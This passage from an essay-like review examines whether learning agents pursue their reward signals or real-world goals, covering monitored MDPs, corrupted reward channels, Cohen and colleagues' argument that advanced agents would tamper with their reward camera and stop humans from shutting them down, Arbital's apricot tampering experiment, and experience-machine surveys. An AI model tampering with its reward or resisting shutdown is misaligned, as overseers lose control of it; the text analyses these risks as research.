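which leaves only 3.85. An agent that cares about $r^E$ therefore takes the large coin unseen. An agent that cared only about the rewards it saw would score the unseen coin at 0 and pay for the monitor on every trip.

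The agent does need the button while it is learning, because it doesn't know at first which coin is larger. Many algorithms explore by assuming that anything untested is very valuable. In the corridor, an agent like this takes the small coin with the monitor off, since that coin is nearer and the monitor costs money. It sees no reward, so nothing corrects its high estimate of the coin, and it goes on taking the small coin forever. To do better, it has to push the button even though it knows this is a waste in the short run. Parisi and colleagues' algorithm avoids the problem by regularly sending the agent to try whatever it has tried least. Once the agent knows what the coins are worth, it can leave the monitor off.

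Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, ran a similar test with a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It can ask to see its reward at a cost of 0.2 per step. They trained three versions, which handled steps with no visible reward in different ways:

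- One version learned to predict the missing reward and used the prediction in its place. It soon stopped asking and kept watering.
- Another counted a missing reward as zero. It asked at every step.
- The last discarded those steps. It learned to ask whenever it watered a plant.

The robot that counted unseen rewards as zero is close to an agent that values its percepts. It kept paying for a number that had no effect on the plants.

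### Rewards that never appear

In the corridor, the agent can always find out what a coin is worth by paying. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can never see some of their rewards. In one example, a human supervisor leaves and the agent stops receiving rewards. Its task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if she were there.

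An agent that can never observe some of its rewards can't learn the best policy, because many different tasks would look the same to it. Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assign the lowest possible value to every reward it can never observe, then follow the best policy on that assumption. In their illustration, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never see, which is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent takes the gold even if the treasure chest is there, so the policy can miss a larger reward.

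A pessimistic agent may never explore, because it expects the worst of everything it hasn't seen. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore uses some episodes to try to observe hidden rewards and the rest to pursue the best worst-case policy. They tested it on a grid with gold worth 0.1, treasure worth 1, a snake worth −10, and several squares whose reward, also −10, is never shown. The agent learned to reach the treasure while avoiding these squares, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. With Parisi and colleagues' algorithm, the agent kept stepping onto the hidden squares, because nothing ever corrected its random first guess about them. Across 48 benchmarks, Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm did better than Parisi and colleagues' on 43 and about equally well on 5.

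Kazemipour and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the policy that does best in the worst case. The limit is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If that chance is one in twenty, the limit is twenty times what it would be if the monitor always worked.

All of these results assume that the monitor shows either the true reward or a blank. Kazemipour and colleagues say they need this assumption to rule out cases such as a monitor that always returns 0.

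### Reward as evidence of value

Philosophers have asked whether the same separation applies to people. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, starts from a puzzle about what corresponds in humans to the reward in these models. It should be simple enough for an innate biological signal to supply, and it should also be what a person is ultimately trying to get. De Font-Reaulx thinks that nothing meets both requirements. If reward is the signal that food or sex triggers, then science and love are only means to more of that signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead achieving goals such as one's children flourishing, it is hard to explain how people learn new goals of this kind, since learning already requires something to aim at.

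His solution is that the reward signal is evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, which the mind estimates and tries to get more of. He compares this to judging distance by sight. Light from an object produces a signal at the retina, and the visual system uses that signal to estimate how far away the object is. The estimate is about the distance, not the retina. Similarly, he says, the mind uses a reward signal to update an estimate that is about value rather than about the signal.

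The arithmetic of learning can stay the same. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward will follow from each situation $s$. When it moves to a new situation $s'$ and receives a signal $r$, it calculates the error

$$\delta = [r + V(s')] - V(s)$$

and adjusts $V(s)$ in that direction. For example, a mouse hears a sound and then gets some cheese, which produces a signal of 1. If the mouse expected nothing before or after the cheese, the error is 1, and it comes to expect something good when it hears the sound. On the textbook view, the mouse has learned that the sound predicts the signal. On de Font-Reaulx's view, it has learned that the sound predicts something valuable, and the signal was its evidence.

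To state this formally, he lets a hidden parameter $\theta$ determine the basic value $u_\theta(s, a, s')$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and ending up in $s'$. The agent never observes $\theta$ and receives only a signal $o$. His condition for learning to succeed is that the signal is right on average:

$$E[o \mid s, a, s'] = u_\theta(s, a, s').$$

If this holds, temporal-difference learning converges on the correct values, provided the agent keeps a separate estimate for each situation and gets enough experience. Noise in the signal doesn't prevent this, because the errors cancel out.

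A biased signal can mislead an agent about its goal. De Font-Reaulx's example is a creature whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. Suppose an apple has a basic value of 1 and produces a signal of 1, while a donut has a basic value of −1 and produces a signal of 3. After a thousand donuts, the creature will be very confident that they are worth 3. A person can sometimes correct this error by reasoning. De Font-Reaulx describes wanting a donut, reading that it contains 600 calories and wanting it less. The correction has to come from other knowledge, because more sugar signals would only have reinforced the mistake.

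His proposal would explain why many people would refuse a device that stimulated their reward system. The stimulation would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. Evidentialism separates the reward signal from what people value, but it leaves open what that is and doesn't guarantee that it is out in the world. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, and imagines a man named Kurt who pursues holiness even though no such property exists. The forum post *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* also treats reward signals as evidence about values, and holds that the values are fictional in roughly the way that Harry Potter is.

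### Signals that lie

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop the assumption that the signal is honest. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent sees

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)),$$

where the function $C_s$ can distort the reward differently in each state. One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The true reward for standing there is low.

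A robot that uses its readings only as evidence might be expected to see through this. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can't unless it has some further information about how readings relate to true rewards. For any world, they construct a mirror image in which every true reward is reversed and the distortion makes up for it:

$$\dot{R}'(s) = 1 - \dot{R}(s), \qquad C'_s(x) = C_s(1 - x).$$

Putting $\dot{R}'(s)$ into $C'_s$ gives back $C_s(\dot{R}(s))$, so the robot gets the same readings in both worlds. Suppose standing in the shower has a true reward of 0 and a reading of 1, while baking a cake has a true reward of 0.8 and a reading of 0.8. In the mirror world, the shower's true reward is 1, so its reading is correct, and the cake's true reward is 0.2, so its reading is too high. Because the readings are the same, the robot behaves the same way in both worlds, and any true reward it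 gains in one is offset by an equal loss in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that no strategy can guarantee the robot a loss smaller than half of the largest possible loss.

Their next result is a more direct problem for evidentialism. Even if the robot knows that only a few states have distorted readings and that many states have high true rewards, it can do almost as badly as possible in some worlds, whether it pursues high readings or uses them only as evidence of true reward. With ten states whose readings may be distorted, it loses on average 0.9 of a possible 1 per step. If the robot can't tell which readings are false, the best it can do is go to the state whose reading seems to indicate the highest true reward, but that reading may be false. Everitt and colleagues conclude that treating reward as evidence is not a "fail-safe" solution.

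But this robot is still not a percept-valuing agent, since it would get out of the shower if someone told it that the water was breaking its sensor.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that sufficiently capable agents would take control of their reward signal. Michael Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number always accurately reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and a computer gives it to an AI agent as its reward. The agent has to learn which actions make the number go up.

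Cohen compares two hypotheses the agent could form about its reward. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. Both fit all of the agent's experience as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. If it does, the reward will match the paper, and the agent will reject the distal hypothesis and do whatever gives it the most lasting control over what the camera records.

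The argument has six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal hypothesis as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap compared with what the agent could gain.
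5. The agent's options include some way of gaining lasting control over its reward, which Cohen thinks would require taking over the world.
6. If a game can be won, a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent.

The last two are about the agent's power. Cohen thinks people would shut the agent down if they noticed it interfering with its camera, so the agent would have to be able to stop them. The first four concern what the agent comes to pursue, which is the issue here.

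Assumption 3 matters most, and Cohen describes how it interacts with the others. If the agent thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards, testing them isn't worthwhile. The same can be true over longer periods. Suppose the agent has a million steps left and could gain at most 0.6 per step if the proximal hypothesis were right. The test is worth at most about 0.0006 if the odds against that hypothesis are a billion to one, but up to 300,000 if the odds are even.

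Cohen and colleagues explain the core of the problem by distinguishing a message from its referent, the thing the message is about. When people give an agent a large reward because something in the world satisfied them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them. They add, "no observation can refute that." Any further observation about the reward would be another message, which the agent could interpret the same way.

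### What the paper test refutes

The sheet of paper may show the agent that its goal was never about the box, depending on how the goal relates to the reward. Suppose the box displays 0.4, the paper has a 1 written on it, and the agent receives a reward of 1.

The textbook view defines an agent's goal as whatever best predicts the reward it will receive. Under that definition, the test shows that the distal hypothesis is false, because it wrongly predicted 0.4. For an agent built that way, Cohen's conclusion follows from his assumptions.

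Now suppose that the agent treats the reward as evidence of what its goal is. It considers two possibilities: $B$, that the goal is a high number on the box, and $C$, that the goal is a high number at the camera. Either way, it knows that the camera reads whatever is in front of it. So both $B$ and $C$ predict that holding up the paper will produce a reward of 1, and by Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(B \mid r = 1)}{P(C \mid r = 1)} = \frac{P(r = 1 \mid B)}{P(r = 1 \mid C)} \cdot \frac{P(B)}{P(C)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(C)}.$$

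The test doesn't change the odds, because it only shows the agent how the camera works, which the agent already knew. Cohen and colleagues are right that no observation of this kind can refute $C$, but none can refute $B$ either.

In the interview, Cohen describes reward both as what the agent is trying to maximize and as an observation the agent treats as evidence about its goal. The paper test counts as a refutation only under the first description. Someone who accepts the second can say that the agent learned it can make its camera give a false reading, just as a driver learns that she can push the needle of her fuel gauge with a finger.

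Treating reward as evidence doesn't make the agent safe, though, because its choices now depend on the odds it started with. Suppose it has time either to put up the paper or to improve the world until the box says 0.6. Let $p$ be its probability for $B$. Improving the world is worth 0.6 whichever goal is correct. Putting up the paper is worth 0.4 if $B$ is correct and 1 if $C$ is, so its expected value is

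$$0.4p + (1 - p) = 1 - 0.6p.$$

The agent will put up the paper if $p$ is less than two-thirds. If it had time for both, even a small probability of $C$ would be a reason to put up the paper as well, unless covering the camera kept it from getting information it needed.

De Font-Reaulx's reply to wireheading faces the same difficulty. A manufactured signal is misleading evidence if basic value is something other than the signal. But his model includes the textbook case, in which the signal itself is the target, as a special case. An agent that considers this case likely enough would have a reason to manufacture the signal. The agent refuses to manufacture it only if its starting assumptions, or some evidence besides the signal, count against that possibility.

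### The apricot problem

In Cohen's example, the agent reasons explicitly about where its reward comes from. A similar problem arises in training, even if the system never thinks about its reward. Arbital describes an agent that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate, and proposes a more precise version of the example as an experiment.

In that version, hidden variables $E_1, \ldots, E_n$ describe the environment. $E_1$ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate, and this is what the designers want. The agent sees a camera image that depends on all of these variables, and it receives a reward $R$. During early training, the designers restrict the agent's actions to a narrow range, so that it can affect only some of the variables. The others, which could stand for such things as fake apricots or a hijacked button, stay at zero. As long as they do,

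$$R = E_1.$$

The designers then let the agent change the remaining variables. Some settings of these variables produce reward without an apricot, and more easily than a real apricot would.

Arbital predicts that, with current techniques, the agent would make apricots at first and switch to the easier methods once they became available, though it labels the experiment as untested. The designers want an agent that uses its new abilities to get more apricots onto plates.

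The experiment could falsely appear to succeed if one sensor always showed correctly whether there was an apricot and the agent could not interfere with it. An agent that valued that sensor's reading would then look as if it valued apricots. Arbital therefore requires that the agent eventually be able to interfere with every channel, for example by putting a television screen in front of the camera.

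Arbital considers two ways to solve the problem. One is to find a method that identifies the apricot as a particular cause of the agent's percepts while the agent is still passive, and then keeps the agent aimed at that cause. The other is to train the agent not to tamper. The designers would expand what the agent could do several times, each time using an extra signal to mark the new tricks as fake ways of getting reward. Later they would switch off the extra signal and see whether the agent had learned not to tamper in general.

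The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that training an agent against tampering is closer to something people could try, but that the agent may learn only to avoid interfering with its reward by its own actions. In his example, somebody else starts to interfere with the reward button. An agent aimed at apricots would go on producing apricots, but he has less hope for one that had merely learned not to tamper.

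### Underdetermined goals and impossible goals

The examples of the shower, the box and the apricot show that an agent's signals can fit several goals equally well, so the signals alone may not determine which goal it acquires. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The conclusion of the argument from access is much stronger: the agent's goal must be about its signals because it receives only signals.

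Underdetermination doesn't support that conclusion, because it applies to goals about signals too. If the agent treats the reward as evidence of its goal, it can't learn from any observation whether the goal is a high number at the camera or in the computer's memory. If underdetermination ruled out a goal about the box, it would also rule out a goal about the camera, just as a requirement of direct access would.

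An agent can know exactly what it values and still be unable to learn how to get it. The forum post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives a small example. An agent has two actions, one of which leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0. It knows the rewards but not which action leads to which state, and it observes the same thing whatever happens, so it will never find out which action is better. Its goal is still clear, and it is about the state of the world.

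Cohen says in the interview that an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis would, in the box example, try to make the world better, so he doesn't rule out goals about the world. But he thinks agents are unlikely to become or remain convinced of it without a strong bias in its favor. The dispute is therefore partly about how strong that bias would have to be and whether designers could supply it.

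### Assumptions that could settle the question

Cohen himself gives a case where the bias would be strong enough. For a program that only plays chess, "I am rewarded for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than "I am on Earth, and a computer rewards me when it registers a win in a simulated game." He thinks the program would assume the simpler one and never test it. In his terms, the program believes that reward comes from winning. Other people would say that it just wants to win, and Cohen says this describes the same thing.

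How simple a hypothesis has to be to stop an agent from running the test depends on the agent's starting probabilities. One common rule halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. Under this rule, an extra 30 bits, about four letters of computer text, makes the odds against the longer hypothesis roughly a billion to one, so a modest difference in length could be enough. Cohen replies that the difference may disappear for the agents that concern him, because an agent that does useful work in the world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, and can then state the proximal hypothesis with little extra length.

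Designers could also try to teach the agent that paper doesn't count. Cohen considers giving people a button that cancels a false reward. But the agent can revise the proximal hypothesis so that the reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. The revised hypothesis fits the new data as well as the distal one does. It is slightly longer, though, and Cohen says that enough lessons of this kind might make it so complicated that the agent would ignore it. He would like people to study whether this approach could work.

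Some researchers question whether trained systems pursue reward at all. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games. To do well, it has to work out each game's aim as it plays, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. He is right that such an agent needs evidence about its goal. But it has a reason to fake that evidence only if it gives some weight to the possibility that the evidence is the goal, so the argument again depends on assumption 3.

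Everitt and colleagues suggest getting evidence about rewards from several places. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward for a state only by being in that state, so it has nothing to check a false reading in the shower against. It could instead learn about the shower from other sources, such as a person's careful evaluation or stories about how people live. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which distorts what the agent sees there. If the agent sees a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second, three combinations of true rewards are possible: 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If it can see both rewards from each state and gets 0 and 1 both times, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other combination would require both states to be distorted.

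More generally, if at most $q$ states distort what the agent sees, it can learn every true reward as long as it can view each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, in which case it takes a majority vote. This is like the kangaroo rat, which can detect a snake by sight or by sound. The agent has to assume the limit on how many states are distorted, because the signals can't establish it. Everitt and colleagues note that if every state were distorted in a consistent way, the agent couldn't tell. Their agent also assumes that the reports are about a true reward. An agent that considered whether its goal was the reports themselves would still be in the same position as Cohen's agent.

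Cohen argues that an agent faces the same problem if it learns by watching people instead of receiving rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent observes human actions and tries to infer their purpose. It may infer that people acted to make good things happen, or that they acted to get human-like actions recorded in its memory, since their actions reliably had that result too. Cohen thinks the agent might find the second, proximal hypothesis less plausible here than with reward.

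Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant-watering robot provides some evidence of how built-in assumptions work in practice. In one experiment, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is unsolvable by the standard definition, because nothing the robot sees rules out that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot still watered both sides about equally well. Its neural network treated things that looked alike as having similar rewards, which was correct in this room.

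A second room had cacti on the unmonitored side, where watering one lowered the robot's reward by 1 without the robot seeing it. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the other plants. Cacti had a different code in its input, but the robot had no evidence that the difference mattered. In both rooms, it applied its training to plants whose rewards it had never seen, and this bias led to a good policy in the first room and a bad one in the second.

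They then tried making the robot cautious. They moved some cacti to the monitored side, so the robot could learn about them, and added unfamiliar plants to the unmonitored side. They trained 500 networks to predict reward and had the robot choose its policy by the most pessimistic of ten sampled predictions. An ordinary robot watered one type of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode. The cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often, and still watered the familiar plants.

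Cohen has designed an idealized agent that handles uncertainty about its reward in a similar way. It keeps every reasonably plausible model of the world that fits its experience, and scores each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. In the example of the box, putting up the paper would score 0.4, because the agent would not have ruled out the distal hypothesis, while improving the world would score 0.6. The agent would therefore have no reason to run the test that might refute the distal hypothesis. When all of its options look bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it and learns from what happens. Cohen says it will eventually do at least as well as the mentor. How much better it can do depends on how pessimistic its designers make it.

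## Evidence from human choices and theories of behaviour

People get all their evidence about the world through their senses, and researchers have studied people more closely than any other agent. If agents could value only their own inner states, human choices should show it. Psychological hedonists think human choices do show this. They believe people ultimately want only their own pleasure, and want food, friends and children only as ways of getting it.

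### Butler's reply to the hedonists

The English clergyman Joseph Butler answered this view in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He observed that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, and argued that they couldn't if they had no appetite for food. The pleasure depends on a prior desire, so he concluded that the desire is for the food and not the pleasure.

Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, points out that not every pleasure depends on a prior desire, since someone can enjoy a cool breeze without having wanted one. But Butler's argument requires only that some do, and some seem to. For example, a football fan is delighted by a win that everyone else in the room is indifferent to.

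The philosopher Elliott Sober (1992) raises a more serious objection. He points out that Butler's premises are about what people want, while hedonism is about why they want it. A hedonist can agree that people want food and say that they want it because they expect to enjoy it. The pleasure comes after the desire, but the expectation of pleasure could come before the desire and cause it.

In 1751 the Scottish judge Lord Kames published a version of the argument that might have closed this gap. He claimed that nobody can look forward to the gratification of doing a kind deed until they want to do it, because without the desire there would be no gratification. Tilley shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose a woman has no interest in birds, but a friend who knows her well tells her that she would love birdwatching. She believes him, starts wanting to see a kingfisher, and is thrilled when she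 does. As Butler says, she wouldn't have been thrilled without the desire, but her expectation of pleasure came first and produced the desire, as a hedonist would say.

Some philosophers think that Butler was attacking a cruder view, on which a desire for a watch is really a desire for the pleasure of owning one. Tilley doubts that Butler's argument refutes this view either. It assumes that people desire things other than pleasure, which holders of the cruder view deny.

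Butler's observation still undermines a popular reason for believing in hedonism. People usually feel pleased when they get what they want, and many conclude that they must have wanted it for the pleasure. But if getting what one wants causes the pleasure, the birdwatcher will be thrilled by the kingfisher whether she wanted to see it because of her friend's prediction, because of a childhood fascination or for no reason she could name. Her pleasure is therefore no evidence about her motive, just as a rising counter on an ordinary day is no evidence that the stamp robot is aiming for a high count. Tilley does not argue for or against Butler's premise, but he finds it plausible and says that many philosophers accept it.

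### The experience machine

One can find out whether someone wants a thing or the pleasure it brings by offering them the pleasure without the thing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could do this for a whole life. Neuropsychologists would stimulate a person's brain to give her the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She would think it was all real. Nozick asked whether his readers would plug in, and he expected them to refuse. He thought people want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make.

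The experience machine tests more than hedonism because it can supply any experience, including difficult or sad ones. Someone who refuses it therefore seems to care about something besides experiences. The machine is like the photograph in front of the robot's sensor, except that it permanently replaces the input to all of a person's senses.

Nozick put his question only to his readers, but in 2012 Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, gave questionnaires to students in four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven versions of the experience machine story. Weijers (2014) reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's version (84%) preferred reality.

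He also asked for their reasons, and some of these had little to do with reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break. In Nozick's 1974 version, users come out every two years to choose their next experiences, and 9% of those who refused said this would be depressing, or something similar. A hedonist could give the same reason. Nozick removed the problem in 1989 by making the choice permanent. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help people stick to the story. In 2018, Guido Löhr found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had added to the story or ignored parts of it, compared with 39% of non-philosophers.

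In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tried less outlandish offers than Nozick's machine. In their short version of his story, 29% of participants accepted the machine. When the offer was a pill that provided pleasant experiences, 53% accepted, and 89% accepted a pill that would improve their general functioning. The experience pill changes how someone feels but not what she sees and hears, so she would still live among real people. This fits the idea that many people want pleasure but don't want to lose touch with the world to get it. Participants may also just be more used to pills than to tanks and electrodes, and the surveys can't separate these explanations.

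### Starting inside the machine

A person who refuses the machine might value reality, or she might only be attached to the life she has. Status quo bias is an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. In one experiment that Weijers describes, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them swap it for the other, but only about 10% did.

A reversed scenario can test for this bias. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave a machine they are already in. If they only want to keep what they have, they should want to stay. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) tried this with American undergraduates, whom The Chronicle of Higher Education describes as having no previous exposure to philosophy. A stranger tells them that their whole life so far has been a simulation and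 asks whether they want to unplug. There were 24 students in each of three groups:

- The first group learned nothing about their real life, and 54% chose reality.
- The second learned that they were really in a maximum security prison, and 13% chose reality.
- The third learned that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 50% chose reality.

In another version, De Brigard also told participants that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and 59% wanted to stay in the machine. He concluded that status quo bias explains the usual reaction to Nozick's story, and that the reaction therefore isn't evidence that people value contact with reality.

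His results show that the reaction depends heavily on where people start. But if people had cared only about keeping what they had, their answers should have been roughly the reverse of those to Nozick's question, with about 84% staying in the machine and 16% leaving. In the first group, 54% left. The comparison is rough because different students answered the two questions, and with 24 people in a group, the share in a larger population could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Still, it suggests that attachment to the status quo is only part of the explanation.

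Status quo bias wouldn't help a psychological hedonist explain these choices. Half of the third group chose to keep their ordinary lives rather than live as a millionaire in Monaco. Some of them may have expected to be miserable among strangers, but any who were simply attached to their own lives wanted something other than the most pleasant experiences available.

They may have been attached to other people. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) describes a philosopher who leaves an experience machine for a short visit to reality. He finds that nearly all of his friends and family are either in experience machines themselves or don't exist in reality. His father does exist, but isn't the man he knows. The philosopher can go back in and forget that he ever left. He might choose to do so out of loyalty to the only family he has ever had, rather than indifference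 to reality.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much relationships matter by surveying American adults online. Of 140 people offered a machine, 42% said that accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 people that all their friends and family had already moved into separate machines and that they would never see them again, in reality or in the machine, though the machine would provide convincing copies. This time 68% accepted. People therefore seem to value staying in reality in large part because they value staying with particular people. This is evidence against the view that people value reality in the abstract, but friends also exist outside a person's perceptions, so valuing them is still valuing something other than perceptions. Hedonism can also explain the result, since a world without friends would be less pleasant.

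### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers also tried to write a version in which neither option is the status quo. A stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half of his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He has to choose the machine or reality for good, and he won't remember choosing. About 55% of the 77 students who read this story said that Boris should choose the machine. In Nozick's version, which asks what readers would do themselves, 16% said they would plug in.

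The two stories differ in several ways, so status quo bias can't explain the whole 39-point gap. An earlier survey by Weijers isolates the bias's effect better, because both groups gave advice about a stranger. Of the students told that the stranger had lived only in reality, 45 of 93 (48%) recommended the machine, compared with 75 of 124 (60%) of those told that he had already spent half his life in one. The 12-point difference is on the edge of statistical significance.

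Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that someone who values both reality and pleasure could still recommend the machine to Boris, because his life in it would be far more enjoyable than his real one. Valuing both would also explain why De Brigard's students were much more willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and gave it to 81 people online. Of these, 73 (90%) chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

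Rowland's survey had no option for people who thought the choice made no difference, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a mistake large enough to severely undermine the study. Rowland replies that participants had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference, while most said that reality matters in itself. Also, people who didn't care would have split about evenly between the two options.

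There is a further difficulty, which philosophers call the freebie problem. Suppose someone is 95% sure that only pleasure matters, and thinks there is a 5% chance that reality is worth another 10 units of well-being. If each life contains 100 units of pleasure, the real life has an expected value of

$$100 + 0.05 \times 10 = 100.5,$$

and the life in the machine has an expected value of 100. Even a nearly convinced hedonist should choose reality when it costs nothing. The surveys that come closest to isolating reality are therefore also the ones in which choosing it says least about how much people value it.

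### What the answers can show

These surveys are poor evidence of how much most people would sacrifice for contact with the world, because respondents gave nothing up and small changes of wording changed the results a great deal. Stevenson, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, suggests that people who respond to such stories are calculating payoffs and trade-offs rather than reporting what they value. Someone who values reality highly could still plug in to escape chronic pain.

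But psychological hedonism is a claim about everyone, so a single counterexample would refute it. Three of De Brigard's 24 students said they would leave a comfortable simulation for a maximum security prison. If even one of them understood the question and meant the answer, that person wants something more than pleasant experiences.

A hedonist can question whether people who say they would refuse to plug into an experience machine mean it, or suggest that they refuse because the idea frightens them and they want to avoid the fear. That is possible, since people do put off going to the dentist even when it means more pain later. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein goes further and argues that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire for a life in touch with reality. But even if people came to want a real life this way, a real life may still be what they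 want now. A birdwatcher who started because she expected to enjoy herself may by now want kingfishers to survive in places she will never visit.

The surveys also asked different questions. De Brigard asked students whether they wanted to unplug. Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for Boris "for himself", which is a question about his well-being, and told people to ignore the effects on everyone else, including his family. A student could answer that the machine would be best for Boris and still refuse it for herself, because she wants to raise her own children and doesn't see this as something she does for her own benefit.

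### What people value and what is good for them

The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the difference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining that he meets a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal. He feels for the stranger and strongly wants them to recover. They part, and Parfit forgets about the meeting. Much later the stranger recovers, but Parfit never finds out.

Parfit wanted the recovery, and it happened. He didn't want it for the pleasure of hearing the news, since he had no reason to expect any. But he thought it implausible that the recovery made his own life go better, and most people agree. If they are right, people can value things that don't improve their well-being.

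One explanation is the experience requirement, the view that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects their experiences. Hedonists about well-being accept it, and so can people who think experiences of understanding or beauty are good for us apart from the pleasure they bring. On this view, a Nobel Prize is good for the winner only because of what it leads her to feel and think.

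The best defence of the experience requirement starts from the idea that well-being is a fact about the person. In "The Limits of Well-Being" (1992), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that something can therefore benefit a person only if it changes the person, not just the world around them. The stranger's recovery changed the stranger's body and left Parfit as he was. It would be odd if doctors in another city could improve Parfit's life by treating someone he had forgotten. Kagan's argument allows for changes in a person's body as well as their mind, so a defender of the experience requirement has to add that bodily changes matter only if the person feels them. Many people find that plausible too. For example, a scar that never hurts and that nobody sees doesn't seem to make anyone worse off.

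Kagan also gives the usual counterexample, in which a businessman dies happy, thinking that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him. In one version he was right, and in the other they were all deceiving him for their own gain. The two lives felt the same to him, but most people think the first was better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism about well-being, suggest that in similar cases people are judging something else, such as how much good each life did for the world. This reply is weaker here, because the businessman may have done the same things in both lives. A hedonist can say instead that people pity the deceived man because they know what he would have felt if he had found out.

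Whoever wins this dispute, the experience requirement doesn't support the argument from access, because it concerns what is good for the businessman, not what he wanted. Nozick's readers often make the reverse mistake of inferring that reality must be good for people because they want it. But people want many things for the sake of others, or for no one's sake.

### Perceptual control theory

Some scientific theories seem to treat human goals as goals about perception. In his main book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), the American engineer William Powers argued that people act to keep their perceptions close to certain reference values, as a thermostat keeps its reading close to a set temperature. Most psychologists of the time thought of behaviour as a response to a stimulus.

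Take a driver in a crosswind. Let $q$ be the car's distance from the center of the lane, $d$ the distance that the wind alone would push it, and $o$ the effect of her steering, so that $q = o + d$. She compares the distance she perceives with a reference value $r$ and steers in proportion to the difference. If she perceives the distance correctly, $o = G(r - q)$, where $G$ measures how strongly she reacts. Combining the two equations gives

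$$q = \frac{Gr + d}{1 + G}.$$

If the driver wants to be in the center ($r = 0$) and $G$ is 99, a gust that would have pushed the car 100 centimeters moves it only 1 centimeter. Someone looking for a pattern in the car's position would find almost none, because the driver cancels nearly all of the effect of each disturbance.

Powers used this as the basis for a method he called the test for the controlled variable. An experimenter guesses which variable a person is controlling, disturbs it, and works out how far it would move if nobody resisted. If it moves much less than that, the experimenter checks that the person's own actions are cancelling the disturbance. Finally, the experimenter blocks the person's view of the variable. If she was controlling it, she should no longer be able to do so.

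In his best-known demonstration, an experimenter and a participant each hold one end of a pair of knotted rubber bands. The participant has secretly decided to keep the knot over a dot on the table, so whenever the experimenter pulls, she pulls back. Her hand movements are only a means of keeping the knot still, though an observer might think she is copying the experimenter's hand. The experimenter can rule out that guess by moving his hand in a way that doesn't disturb the knot, because she then doesn't move hers.

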